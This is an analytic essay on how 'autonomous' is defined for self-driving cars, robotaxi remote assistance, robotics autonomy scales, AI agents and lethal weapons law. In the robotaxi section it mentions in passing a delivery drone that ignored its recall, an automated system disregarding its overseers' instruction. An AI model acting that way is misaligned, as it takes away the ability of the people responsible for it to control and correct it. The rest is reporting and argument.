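Engineers sometimes have good reason to let a machine delay obeying. A car driving itself round a tight bend may keep control for a moment after the person in the driver's seat asks for it back, in case she is not ready to steer. Many people would call such a car autonomous. The engineering body SAE International allows for the delay but avoids the word "autonomous" in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, which sets out the standard levels of driving automation. J3016 divides driving into tasks and classifies each driving feature by which tasks the system performs and which it leaves to a person.

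### Who does what

Driving involves strategic decisions, such as whether to go, where, when and by which route; tactical decisions, such as when to overtake and how fast to drive; and operational ones, such as the tiny corrections that keep a car in its lane. J3016 groups the tactical and operational work as the dynamic driving task, which covers steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people. It leaves out the strategic decisions, so a car can perform the whole task without choosing where it goes.

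A feature's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. One vehicle's domain might be a single military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. When the system fails or leaves its domain, a person or the system has to perform the fallback. The person may take over and keep driving, or either may bring the car to a stable stop, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition.

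| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
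| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver has to keep watching the road and correct any mistakes. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must take over when the system prompts them. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. A Level 4 system does not need anyone ready to take over. If the passenger is asleep when the motorway ends, the system brings the car to a safe stop. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could, though it may still pull over in a white-out snowstorm. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems.

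Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 on this scale because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. The levels apply to individual features, not to whole cars. One car may offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks the car after everyone has got out.

According to SAE International, a feature's level expresses what the manufacturer designed it to do, and no set of tests could establish that level conclusively. If a Level 3 user falls asleep, she is still responsible for the fallback, and the feature is still Level 3. A Level 5 system that gets stuck on one particular road is still Level 5. The levels are therefore a good guide to the role a manufacturer intends a person to have, but not to how often people actually have to help.

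### The objections to "autonomous"

Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently. SAE International complains that people gradually extended the word from making decisions to everything a system does, until it meant the same as "automated". A lane-keeping feature automates some steering, but the driver still makes nearly all the decisions. People also disagree about which levels of driving automation count as autonomous. Some reserve the word for Level 5, some use it for every level, and some American states have defined it to cover roughly Level 3 and above.

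Another complaint is that the word "autonomous" hides reliance on outside help. If a car needs information or cooperation from elsewhere for an important function, SAE International would call it cooperative, not autonomous. This is a useful warning, but applied strictly, it would mean that almost no human driver is autonomous either. A taxi driver who listens to traffic reports also gets important information from elsewhere. As Castelfranchi's account of autonomy suggests, saying what a car depends on others for is more informative than labeling it cooperative or autonomous.

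The last objection comes from law, where autonomy means the capacity for self-government. SAE International argues that even the most advanced driving systems lack this capacity because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. The point about algorithms is weak if, as Hooker argued, a machine that runs on a program can still act on reasons. The point about commands is much stronger, because a driving system has executive autonomy over its manoeuvres but someone else chooses its destination.

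Software can take over some of the strategic decisions too. A company's software might send an empty taxi to a stadium because a match is about to finish, without anyone specifying the stadium. SAE International accepts that timing, routes and even destinations may be automated, but describes the software as serving purposes that a dispatcher has defined, which would make reaching the stadium only an instrumental goal.

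### A shuttle on a track and a car in the rain

SAE International's levels, numbered 0 to 5, name different divisions of labour between the human driver and the driving system. SAE rejects reading them as a scale of intelligence, and a Level 4 feature is not necessarily better or more sophisticated than a Level 3 one. There are also no fractional levels, such as 2.5.

Driverless airport shuttles have carried passengers along enclosed tracks for decades, and they can count as Level 4. Each follows a fixed course behind barriers that keep out people, traffic and bad weather. A Level 3 car on an open road has to deal with lorries, cyclists and rain, which is a far harder technical problem, even though a person must be ready to take over.

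The shuttle can run without a person mainly because its builders removed most of the problems it would otherwise have to solve. Engineers can therefore reach a higher level of automation by making a system more capable or by making its surroundings simpler. Suppose a Level 3 car sometimes needs a person because it cannot find a safe place to stop. Its maker could improve the car's ability to find safe places, or confine the car to a road with a wide, empty, continuous shoulder. Either change might bring the car to Level 4, but only the first would make it better at solving problems.

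So a machine can be very independent of human supervision without being at all creative. A creative machine can also still depend on a human. If the Level 3 car found an ingenious way through a flooded junction, its user would still have to be ready to take over at the next request.

### A robotaxi and a blocked road

Suppose a woman orders a Level 4 robotaxi to take her from a railway station to a hospital. The car works only in the city centre, where both places are. That morning, a dispatcher checked that the car was ready and switched on its driving system. The passenger chooses the hospital, and the company's software chooses the route. The driving system decides when to change lanes, when to brake and how much room to leave a cyclist.

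Halfway through its trip, the car comes to unannounced roadworks. It stops and contacts a remote assistant for help. The assistant, who may be hundreds of miles away, looks through the car's cameras and draws a path around the roadworks. The driving system follows the path, doing all the steering and braking itself, and waits when a cyclist gets in the way.

Later, one of the car's computers fails. The system switches to a backup, turns on the hazard lights, pulls over and parks. This is the fallback, and it needs no action from the passenger or the assistant.

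| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Destination | The passenger |
| Route | The company's software, to serve the passenger's choice |
| Manoeuvres in traffic | The driving system |
| Path around the roadworks | The remote assistant suggests it, and the driving system decides whether and when it is safe to follow |
| Fallback | The driving system |

SAE International added terms for remote support when it revised J3016 jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (SAE International, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, 2021). A remote assistant gives information or advice when the car encounters a situation it cannot manage. A person who steers or brakes the car remotely in real time is a remote driver, and remote driving is not driving automation.

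An assistant may give the car "revised goals and/or tasks", but she may not choose its destination or when a trip starts. The goals she gives it are instrumental, such as reaching the far end of the roadworks. In this case she also supplied the new idea, like an owner who tells the robot at the gap to lay the plank across. Someone watching from the pavement would see a car with an empty driver's seat steer past the barriers, and might well credit the car with the idea.

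### How much help robotaxis get

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants can only offer suggestions, and that a truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If no assistant answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

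Some companies' assistants mainly give the vehicle permission rather than ideas. May Mobility wrote that its assistants can approve driving choices that the vehicle has proposed and that may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour. The vehicle can find the solution, and a person then authorises it. At Motional, a stopped car sends the assistant a proposed plan, which she can approve or replace. Judging how independent such a car is requires knowing which of these happened. An approval suggests that the car could choose how to proceed but could not set its own limits, while a replacement suggests that its plan was not good enough.

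Waymo, which runs the largest of the services with published figures here, gave the most detail about staffing. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, so the assistants cannot be driving each car remotely.

The same figures imply a limit on how much help each ride gets. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 706,000 minutes a week. Divided among 400,000 rides, that is less than two minutes each, even if the assistants never pause. A ride could still include several requests, since Waymo wrote that an exchange typically lasts only seconds. If each took ten seconds, there would be time for about ten in every ride.

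The number of requests for help would settle the matter, but only the companies have it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number would mislead because its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers. That objection is fair, but it would not apply to a count of the times a car used the advice. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting past such obstacles, but it does not show that they ask for less help overall, because both figures are shares of an unknown total.

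The companies also differ in what a person can make the car do. Tesla calls its service in Austin fully autonomous, but its remote staff can take direct control of a car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Under J3016, this would count as remote driving. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Specially trained Waymo employees have a tool to prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour to get off a fast road, but by February nobody had used it outside training.

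About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle. Markey's office objected to the overseas staff partly because of delay. Messages between them and a car take a median of about 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for the American centres. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds and 2 metres in 150. The difference could be serious for someone steering the car, but it hardly matters to someone deciding whether the object in front of a stopped car is an empty bag.

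A bigger worry is whether cars reject bad advice. The companies all assured Markey that theirs would, but his office cites a federal investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. One case does not show how often this happens, but it shows that a car can be free to refuse advice and still not recognize when it should. This car deferred to people too much, unlike the delivery drone that ignored its recall.

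In March, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported on Senator Markey's findings. His office announced that he would introduce a bill setting reporting requirements and standards for remote assistants' location, qualifications and delay.

### What lawmakers mean by the word

Lawmakers have not followed SAE International's advice to drop "autonomous". Under section 1 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can immediately intervene in the driving. To pass the Act's self-driving test, it must also be able to do this safely and legally.

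A Level 3 car can meet this definition of autonomous travel, since its user does not have to watch the road. A robotaxi can also meet it if its remote assistants respond only when the car signals for help. A robotaxi would not be travelling autonomously if someone in an office watched the road on a screen for the whole trip, ready to brake, even if she never did.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a vehicle to be able to perform the driving task without a driver within a defined operating area. This excludes Level 3 cars, because they need someone ready to take over. Yet the law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The law therefore makes a form of reliance on outsiders compulsory, although SAE International treats such reliance as a reason not to call a vehicle autonomous.

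California law applies the word "autonomous" to the vehicle rather than to how it is travelling. Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without active physical control or monitoring by a human operator, and an autonomous vehicle as one with that technology built in. A car can therefore be an autonomous vehicle in California even while its owner is driving it. In Britain, that trip would not count as travelling autonomously. SAE International warns against describing vehicles as automated or autonomous, partly because many can be driven either by a person or by a system.

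| | Level 2 car with an attentive driver | Level 3 car with its system driving | Robotaxi with assistants on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: travels autonomously | No | Yes | Yes |
| Germany: has an autonomous driving function | No | No | Yes, with a technical supervisor |
| California: is an autonomous vehicle | No | Yes | Yes |

Despite these differences, all three definitions concern whether a person has to drive or stand by. None requires a vehicle to choose its own goals. This makes sense for road law, which has to settle who is responsible for the driving. That responsibility does not depend on how the passenger chose her destination.

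### A ruling on names

A misleading name can persuade a driver to stop watching a car that needs supervision. In December 2025, California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had adopted a judge's finding that Tesla broke state law by marketing driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had also advertised that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this when the advertisements appeared or at the time of the decision.

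According to the Daily Dot, the judge reasoned that a customer would probably believe a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a driver's constant attention, and that this belief would be wrong both technically and legally. SAE International had already noted that people use "self-driving" for anything from a car with no driver to a car whose system does any part of the driving. Tesla's name was accurate in the loosest of these senses, but the ruling implies that a company cannot rely on that sense when its customers are likely to understand a stronger one.

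The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided the suspension, according to SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* (2026).

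Tesla disputes the finding. Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed on 13 February, in which Tesla calls the department's decision wrong and unconstitutional. Tesla argues that customers are told several times during a purchase that the cars are not fully autonomous, and that the department never showed that anyone was misled. The first argument has some force, because people do read more than a product's name, but a name is poorly chosen if the company has to keep telling customers that it does not mean what it appears to mean.

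In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims, as Claims Journal reported in *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so because there was no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. It did not rule that Tesla's names for its self-driving features were accurate.

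### Keeping the popular word

There is still a good case for calling some cars autonomous. SAE International recommends "Level 4 ADS (automated driving system)-operated vehicle" instead, but few people will use that term in everyday speech. Lawmakers have written "autonomous" into statutes, and even the California department that ruled against Tesla refers to "autonomous vehicle companies". People also understand terms that are false if taken literally, such as "self-cleaning oven".

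The word can also mark an important difference, as when Waymo uses "fully autonomous" to distinguish its driving system from those that rely on people to drive remotely. Passengers mainly want to know whether they have to watch the road, and "autonomous" would be a convenient word for a car in which they don't. A Level 3 car would be autonomous in this sense only while the system was driving, and passengers would have to know that it might alert them to take over.

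Companies use "autonomous" to mean different things. Waymo and Tesla both describe their services as fully autonomous, but Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars, while Waymo says its own staff cannot. SAE International was right that the word tends to hide outside help, but replacing it with a level would not solve this. A car that requested advice once a year and one that requested it at every junction would both be Level 4, provided each could stop safely by itself when nobody answered.

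It seems reasonable, then, to call cars "autonomous" in everyday speech only if nobody has to supervise them, which excludes Level 2 cars, however well they steer. Besides the label and the level, a regulator deciding how many autonomous cars a city can safely have would want to know how often they use human advice, a figure that all seven companies withheld.

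## What autonomy means in robotics, law and policy

Road laws define autonomy mostly by whether a person has to drive or stand by. Roboticists have tried to measure it more finely, and governments use the word in rules for weapons and artificial intelligence in general. These uses don't all measure the same thing, so a machine can be highly autonomous by one and barely so by another.

### One robot on three scales

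Suppose a chemical plant has a robot that looks for leaks at night. An engineer gives it a list of 40 valves. The robot plans a route, drives it, takes a thermal image of each valve, and always sends her a log of where it went. If an image suggests a leak, the robot recommends closing the valve. If the engineer approves from her phone at home, the robot closes the valve with its arm.

The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their 1978 report distinguished ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Later engineers usually cite a version like this:

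| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
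| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The robot is at Level 5 when it closes a valve and at Level 7 when it chooses a route. Each level describes one decision, so the robot as a whole has no level unless someone says which decision matters most. Even Level 10 concerns only whether the computer involves anyone in the decision, so a robot that inspected valves all year without reporting to anyone could still be following the engineer's list.

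In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that the ten levels mainly describe how someone chooses an action, although machines also help people before and after that choice. They divided the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They advised designers to consider how automation would affect its users, who may become complacent or lose their skills, as well as how reliable it is and how serious a mistake would be. These considerations often favour automating the first two stages heavily while leaving people a larger part in risky decisions.

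The inspection robot fits that advice. It takes the images, interprets them and turns the valve without help, but at the third stage it only recommends an action. Its profile for closing valves is therefore high, high, medium, high.

Neither scheme accounts for how hard the work is. A third scheme, ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), does. It was developed by a working group organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it has separate axes for mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from humans. The robot scores low on the first two because its job is simple and the plant has level floors and good maps. It scores high on the third because it rarely needs human help.

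| Scheme | What it measures | The inspection robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | How a person and a computer share one decision | 5 for closing a valve, 7 for the route |
| Four stages | How far the machine does each part of a task | High, high, medium, high |
| ALFUS | How hard the job and surroundings are, and how little help the machine needs | Low, low, high |

The robot is in the middle of the first scale, near the top of the second for most of its work, and low on some axes of the third but high on another. The scores differ because the scales measure different things, and combining them can hide what a buyer needs to know. Another robot might look for cracks in flooded tunnels while an operator corrects it every few minutes. If we score each ALFUS axis out of ten, the plant robot might get 2, 2 and 8, and the tunnel robot 4, 7 and 1. Both average 4, even though the plant robot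 does easy work alone and the tunnel robot does hard work with frequent help.

A creative solution would hardly change the robot's scores. Suppose a pipe blocks the robot's view of a valve, and the robot discovers it can use a polished steel tank as a mirror. It would still need approval to close the valve, so it would stay at Level 5. It could rise to Level 7 without any new ability if the engineer stopped requiring approval and asked only for a report afterwards.

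None of the schemes measures whether a machine chooses its own goals. ALFUS defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals assigned by its operators or another system. A robot could score highest on all three ALFUS axes and still have only executive autonomy.

### Autonomous at what, and where

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues objected to grading the autonomy of whole machines. They argued that no machine or person can do every task in every situation, so autonomy belongs to particular capabilities in particular situations. If steam confuses the inspection robot's camera on a cold night, the robot may need the engineer to tell a leak from a warm pipe, but it can still drive round the plant as well as before. A single lower score for the robot would suggest that it had become worse at everything.

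They also separated self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control). The inspection robot might be able to judge when a valve needs closing but lack permission to close it. A careless owner could also give that permission to a robot that is bad at judging when to close a valve. Raising the robot's level from 5 to 7 makes it more self-directed but no more self-sufficient.

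In one round of United Nations talks about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), one delegation argued that autonomy is a relative term, according to Digital Watch's report *UN GGE on LAWS*. The delegation wanted to speak instead of weapon systems "having autonomous features or functions".

I think this criticism is right, but nobody can assess every capability in every situation. Five capabilities and six kinds of weather already make 30 combinations. A workable compromise is to grade one function at a time and state the conditions, as SAE International does when it gives a driving feature a level and a domain. It is a mistake to then quote the grade without the function and conditions.

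### Two ways to grade an AI agent

Researchers have drawn up similar levels for agents built on language models. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues graded agents by how much control the model has over what a program does. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. One level up, the model chooses between branches written by a programmer. Above that, it decides which functions to call and with what inputs, and then whether to take another step. At the top, the model writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues called this level fully autonomous and argued that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control.

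Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang graded agents' autonomy by the user's role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). An operator directs the agent throughout. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with it. A consultant answers its questions about preferences or specialist matters, and an approver steps in only when the agent needs consent or cannot continue. An observer can only watch the agent and stop it in an emergency. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability.

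The two schemes can rank the same agents in opposite orders:

| Agent | What the model controls | The user's role |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs its own programs, but asks before any risky command | Top level | Approver, the second-highest level |
| Sends each incoming email to one of four departments, with nobody checking | Second level from the bottom | Observer, the highest level |

Risk assessors need to know both that the programming agent can do far more damage with one bad decision and that the email agent may go wrong for longer before anyone notices. Neither grade shows where the agent's goal came from. An agent that writes new code to find the cheapest flight is "fully autonomous" by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, even if the user named the destination and the dates.

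Levels of autonomy describe how designers set an agent up. Records of use, such as OpenAI's count of how often people stepped in to help its automated research intern, show what people then do with it. However, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them, the unit METR also uses for its time horizons. The figures therefore do not show how long the agent ran unattended, which may be much shorter or longer than the time a person would need.

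Counting interventions is an imperfect way to measure an agent's independence. Correcting its method, changing its goal and refusing it a permission each count as one intervention, though each affects a different kind of independence. A low count may mean that the agent needed no help or that nobody was watching. Researchers would also have to record what each intervention changed and how closely people were watching when they did not intervene.

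### When a weapon selects a target

In weapons policy, autonomy depends on whether the system chooses its own targets. The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012. Under the 2023 version, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the earlier version had said "human operator", but the change matters little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

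The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, even if it finds its own way to them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the directive's categories with terms that academics prefer. "Semi-autonomous" roughly corresponds to having a human "in the loop", and "supervised autonomous" to having a human "on the loop". Others speak of "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment". Some of these phrases describe what a weapon can do and others describe policy, but people often use them interchangeably.

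One result is that officials and world leaders cite an American rule requiring a human in the loop, but no such rule exists. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive instead requires weapons to be built so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, which they might do by deciding where and when to activate a weapon.

American doctrine may be moving towards the second arrangement. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes revised targeting principles, approved in April 2026, that envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the document, a human currently initiates those actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously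 select or strike targets. That statement is compatible with the principles if it describes only current practice.

Under British road law, a car is not travelling autonomously if a supervisor is ready to brake, but under the American directive, a weapon is autonomous even if someone is watching it and ready to call off the attack.

In September 2026, a group of governmental experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (paragraph 25 of the group's report, quoted in Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

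The word "capable" in that paragraph bases the description on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put this on record before the report's adoption. The group had considered, but not adopted, wording based on a weapon's primary function or the purpose of its design. SAE International, by contrast, classifies driving features by what the manufacturer designed them to do. A weapon that could choose targets by itself would meet the UN description even if its manufacturer intended an operator to choose every target.

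People nearly always specify something about what a weapon should attack, so the experts also had to say how much instruction would exclude a weapon from the description. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), an earlier draft, stated that a weapon could still fit the description if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. According to the chair's explanation of the final version, a weapon still fits the description if officers name a category of targets and the system determines which members of it to attack, but not if the officers have themselves identified the particular group, such as one formation.

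| Weapon | Under the US directive | Under the UN description |
|---|---|---|
| A drone whose pilot picks each target and fires | Not autonomous | Not covered |
| A missile sent at a column of tanks that officers have identified | Semi-autonomous | Not covered |
| A drone sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley | Autonomous | Covered |
| The same drone, with an operator who can call off each attack | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Covered, on the chair's reading |

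Some delegations thought the exception for an identified group left a loophole. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland argued that the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels. If a missile reaches the tanks in two minutes, they are probably still where the officers saw them. But if a drone searches for six hours, the tanks may have left and a refugee convoy may have stopped in the same place. The officers chose a particular group in both cases, but they have much less control over what the drone hits.

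Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would require a person to have determined each target, to "a specific group of targets", which might let the system find individual targets within a category. The experts kept the second phrase, but the chair recorded an understanding that a category alone does not qualify as a specific group.

The description also makes it hard to tell which components are part of a weapon. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that each was necessary for the weapon to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In a network, one sensor may spot a target today and another tomorrow, so the parts that make up the weapon can change during a single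 operation. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that states might then have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon. The same problem arose in a harmless setting with the reinforcement learner Agent57.

In a working paper, Sari (2026) argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should rest on how decisions are divided between operator and system. He writes that even a truly autonomous weapon does not fully automate target selection, because operational and legal criteria have already narrowed the range of possible targets. This division is a better basis for a definition than whether there is "intervention". The officers who sent the drone into the valley chose the valley, the hour and the category of target, and the drone chose the tank. Listing the decisions in this way shows which ones people made and which they left to the machine, much as J3016 does for driving.

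### What a land mine does on its own

UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, counts anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines, which operate through trigger mechanisms once someone has activated them, among the weapons with autonomous functions. "Autonomous" here describes unattended operation, though readers could easily mistake it for a claim about goals.

Suppose a soldier buried a mine twenty years ago, and today it kills a farmer. Nobody was operating the mine or knew the farmer was there, and the soldier may be dead. A newspaper could truthfully report that a weapon with autonomous functions had killed a man without human intervention. The mine worked unattended for two decades, but it never chose a goal or decided to kill the farmer. Its charge goes off when there is enough weight on the plate, whether from a person or a cow.

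This mistake is easier to make about a weapon that "selects" its targets than about a mine, because the word suggests a preference. The drone in the valley selects a tank by matching what its sensors detect with the category its officers gave it, and destroying that tank serves the purpose they sent it for. Like the delivery drone that chose the order of its parcels but had to empty the depot, it can choose individual targets but not its mission.

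Goal autonomy would require a different kind of evidence. If the drone stopped attacking tanks and began to guard a bridge, and investigators had ruled out a fault, a hidden instruction and an unforeseen effect of its training, they would have some reason to think it had adopted a goal of its own. An attack on a bus would not be enough, since the drone may have mistaken the bus for a tank. An ingenious way of finding tanks, such as following their tracks in the snow, would not be enough either.

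The mistake matters because it shifts attention from the people who laid the mine or launched the drone to the device. Those people chose to use a weapon whose particular victims they could not foresee. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) makes the same point about autonomous weapons generally, noting that the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when and where. This uncertainty is a reason to limit which weapons people may activate, whether or not the weapons are clever.

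### Why legislators keep the word broad

Laws that cover artificial intelligence in general set an even lower bar for autonomy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission said that this excludes systems designed to work only with full manual human involvement. A system that needs a person to type something in, but then produces its output by itself, is independent enough to qualify.

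A spam filter meets this condition, and a pocket calculator seems to as well. The Act excludes the calculator through a separate condition, that an AI system must infer from its input how to generate its output. The Commission uses inference to separate AI from simpler software that only follows rules people have written. The autonomy condition therefore barely narrows the definition, and a company that calls its product autonomous because the Act covers it has said almost nothing about the product.

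The OECD, whose definition the European one closely resembles, explained autonomy in a 2024 memorandum as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated autonomy to it. The OECD's original 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", which a 2023 revision changed to "explicit or implicit objectives". An objective can be implicit because a system learned it from training examples that people chose, as a spam filter does when nobody writes down what spam is. The revision therefore does not imply that machines choose their own goals.

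| Text | What it takes for a system to be autonomous |
|---|---|
| US directive on weapons | It can select and attack targets without further intervention |
| UN experts' description | The same, with identification of the target and loss of life added |
| EU AI Act | It has some independence from human involvement |
| OECD memorandum | A matter of degree: how far it can learn or act without people after they delegate to it |

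A legal definition of autonomy determines which systems a set of rules covers, so legislators have good reason to include systems that a philosopher might not call self-ruling. If the AI Act covered only machines that chose their own final goals, it would not cover a program that rejected job applicants on its employer's instructions. The applicants would be no better off just because the employer had set the goal. Rules on weapons are likewise meant to prevent a drone from killing the wrong people, even when someone else chose its mission.

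A broad definition is also harder to evade. If a weapon with an idle supervisor didn't count as autonomous, a manufacturer could avoid the definition by adding a supervisor's station. Germany told the experts that the description should be broad, and Nigeria praised it for focusing on what systems do rather than on a particular technology. Ireland thought it futile to look for a watertight definition before negotiations had begun. These positions are sensible because the treaty would cover machines that engineers have yet to build.

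A law can define autonomous weapons broadly without prohibiting all of them. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states not to narrow the description of autonomous weapons in the July draft, and treated prohibitions separately. The draft prohibited weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the remaining ones to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A warship stays military, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a weapon detects it.

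Broad wording means states can agree on a text and disagree about what it requires. Turkey accepted the experts' text on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and that references to human control did not mean constant direct control. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots complained that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported. A definition that covers too much can also burden people whose equipment poses little danger, as the weather station example shows.

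The convention's review conference considered the experts' work in November 2026 but did not open negotiations on a binding treaty. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. In a statement in A News, the ICRC described the outcome as a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had approved the month before.
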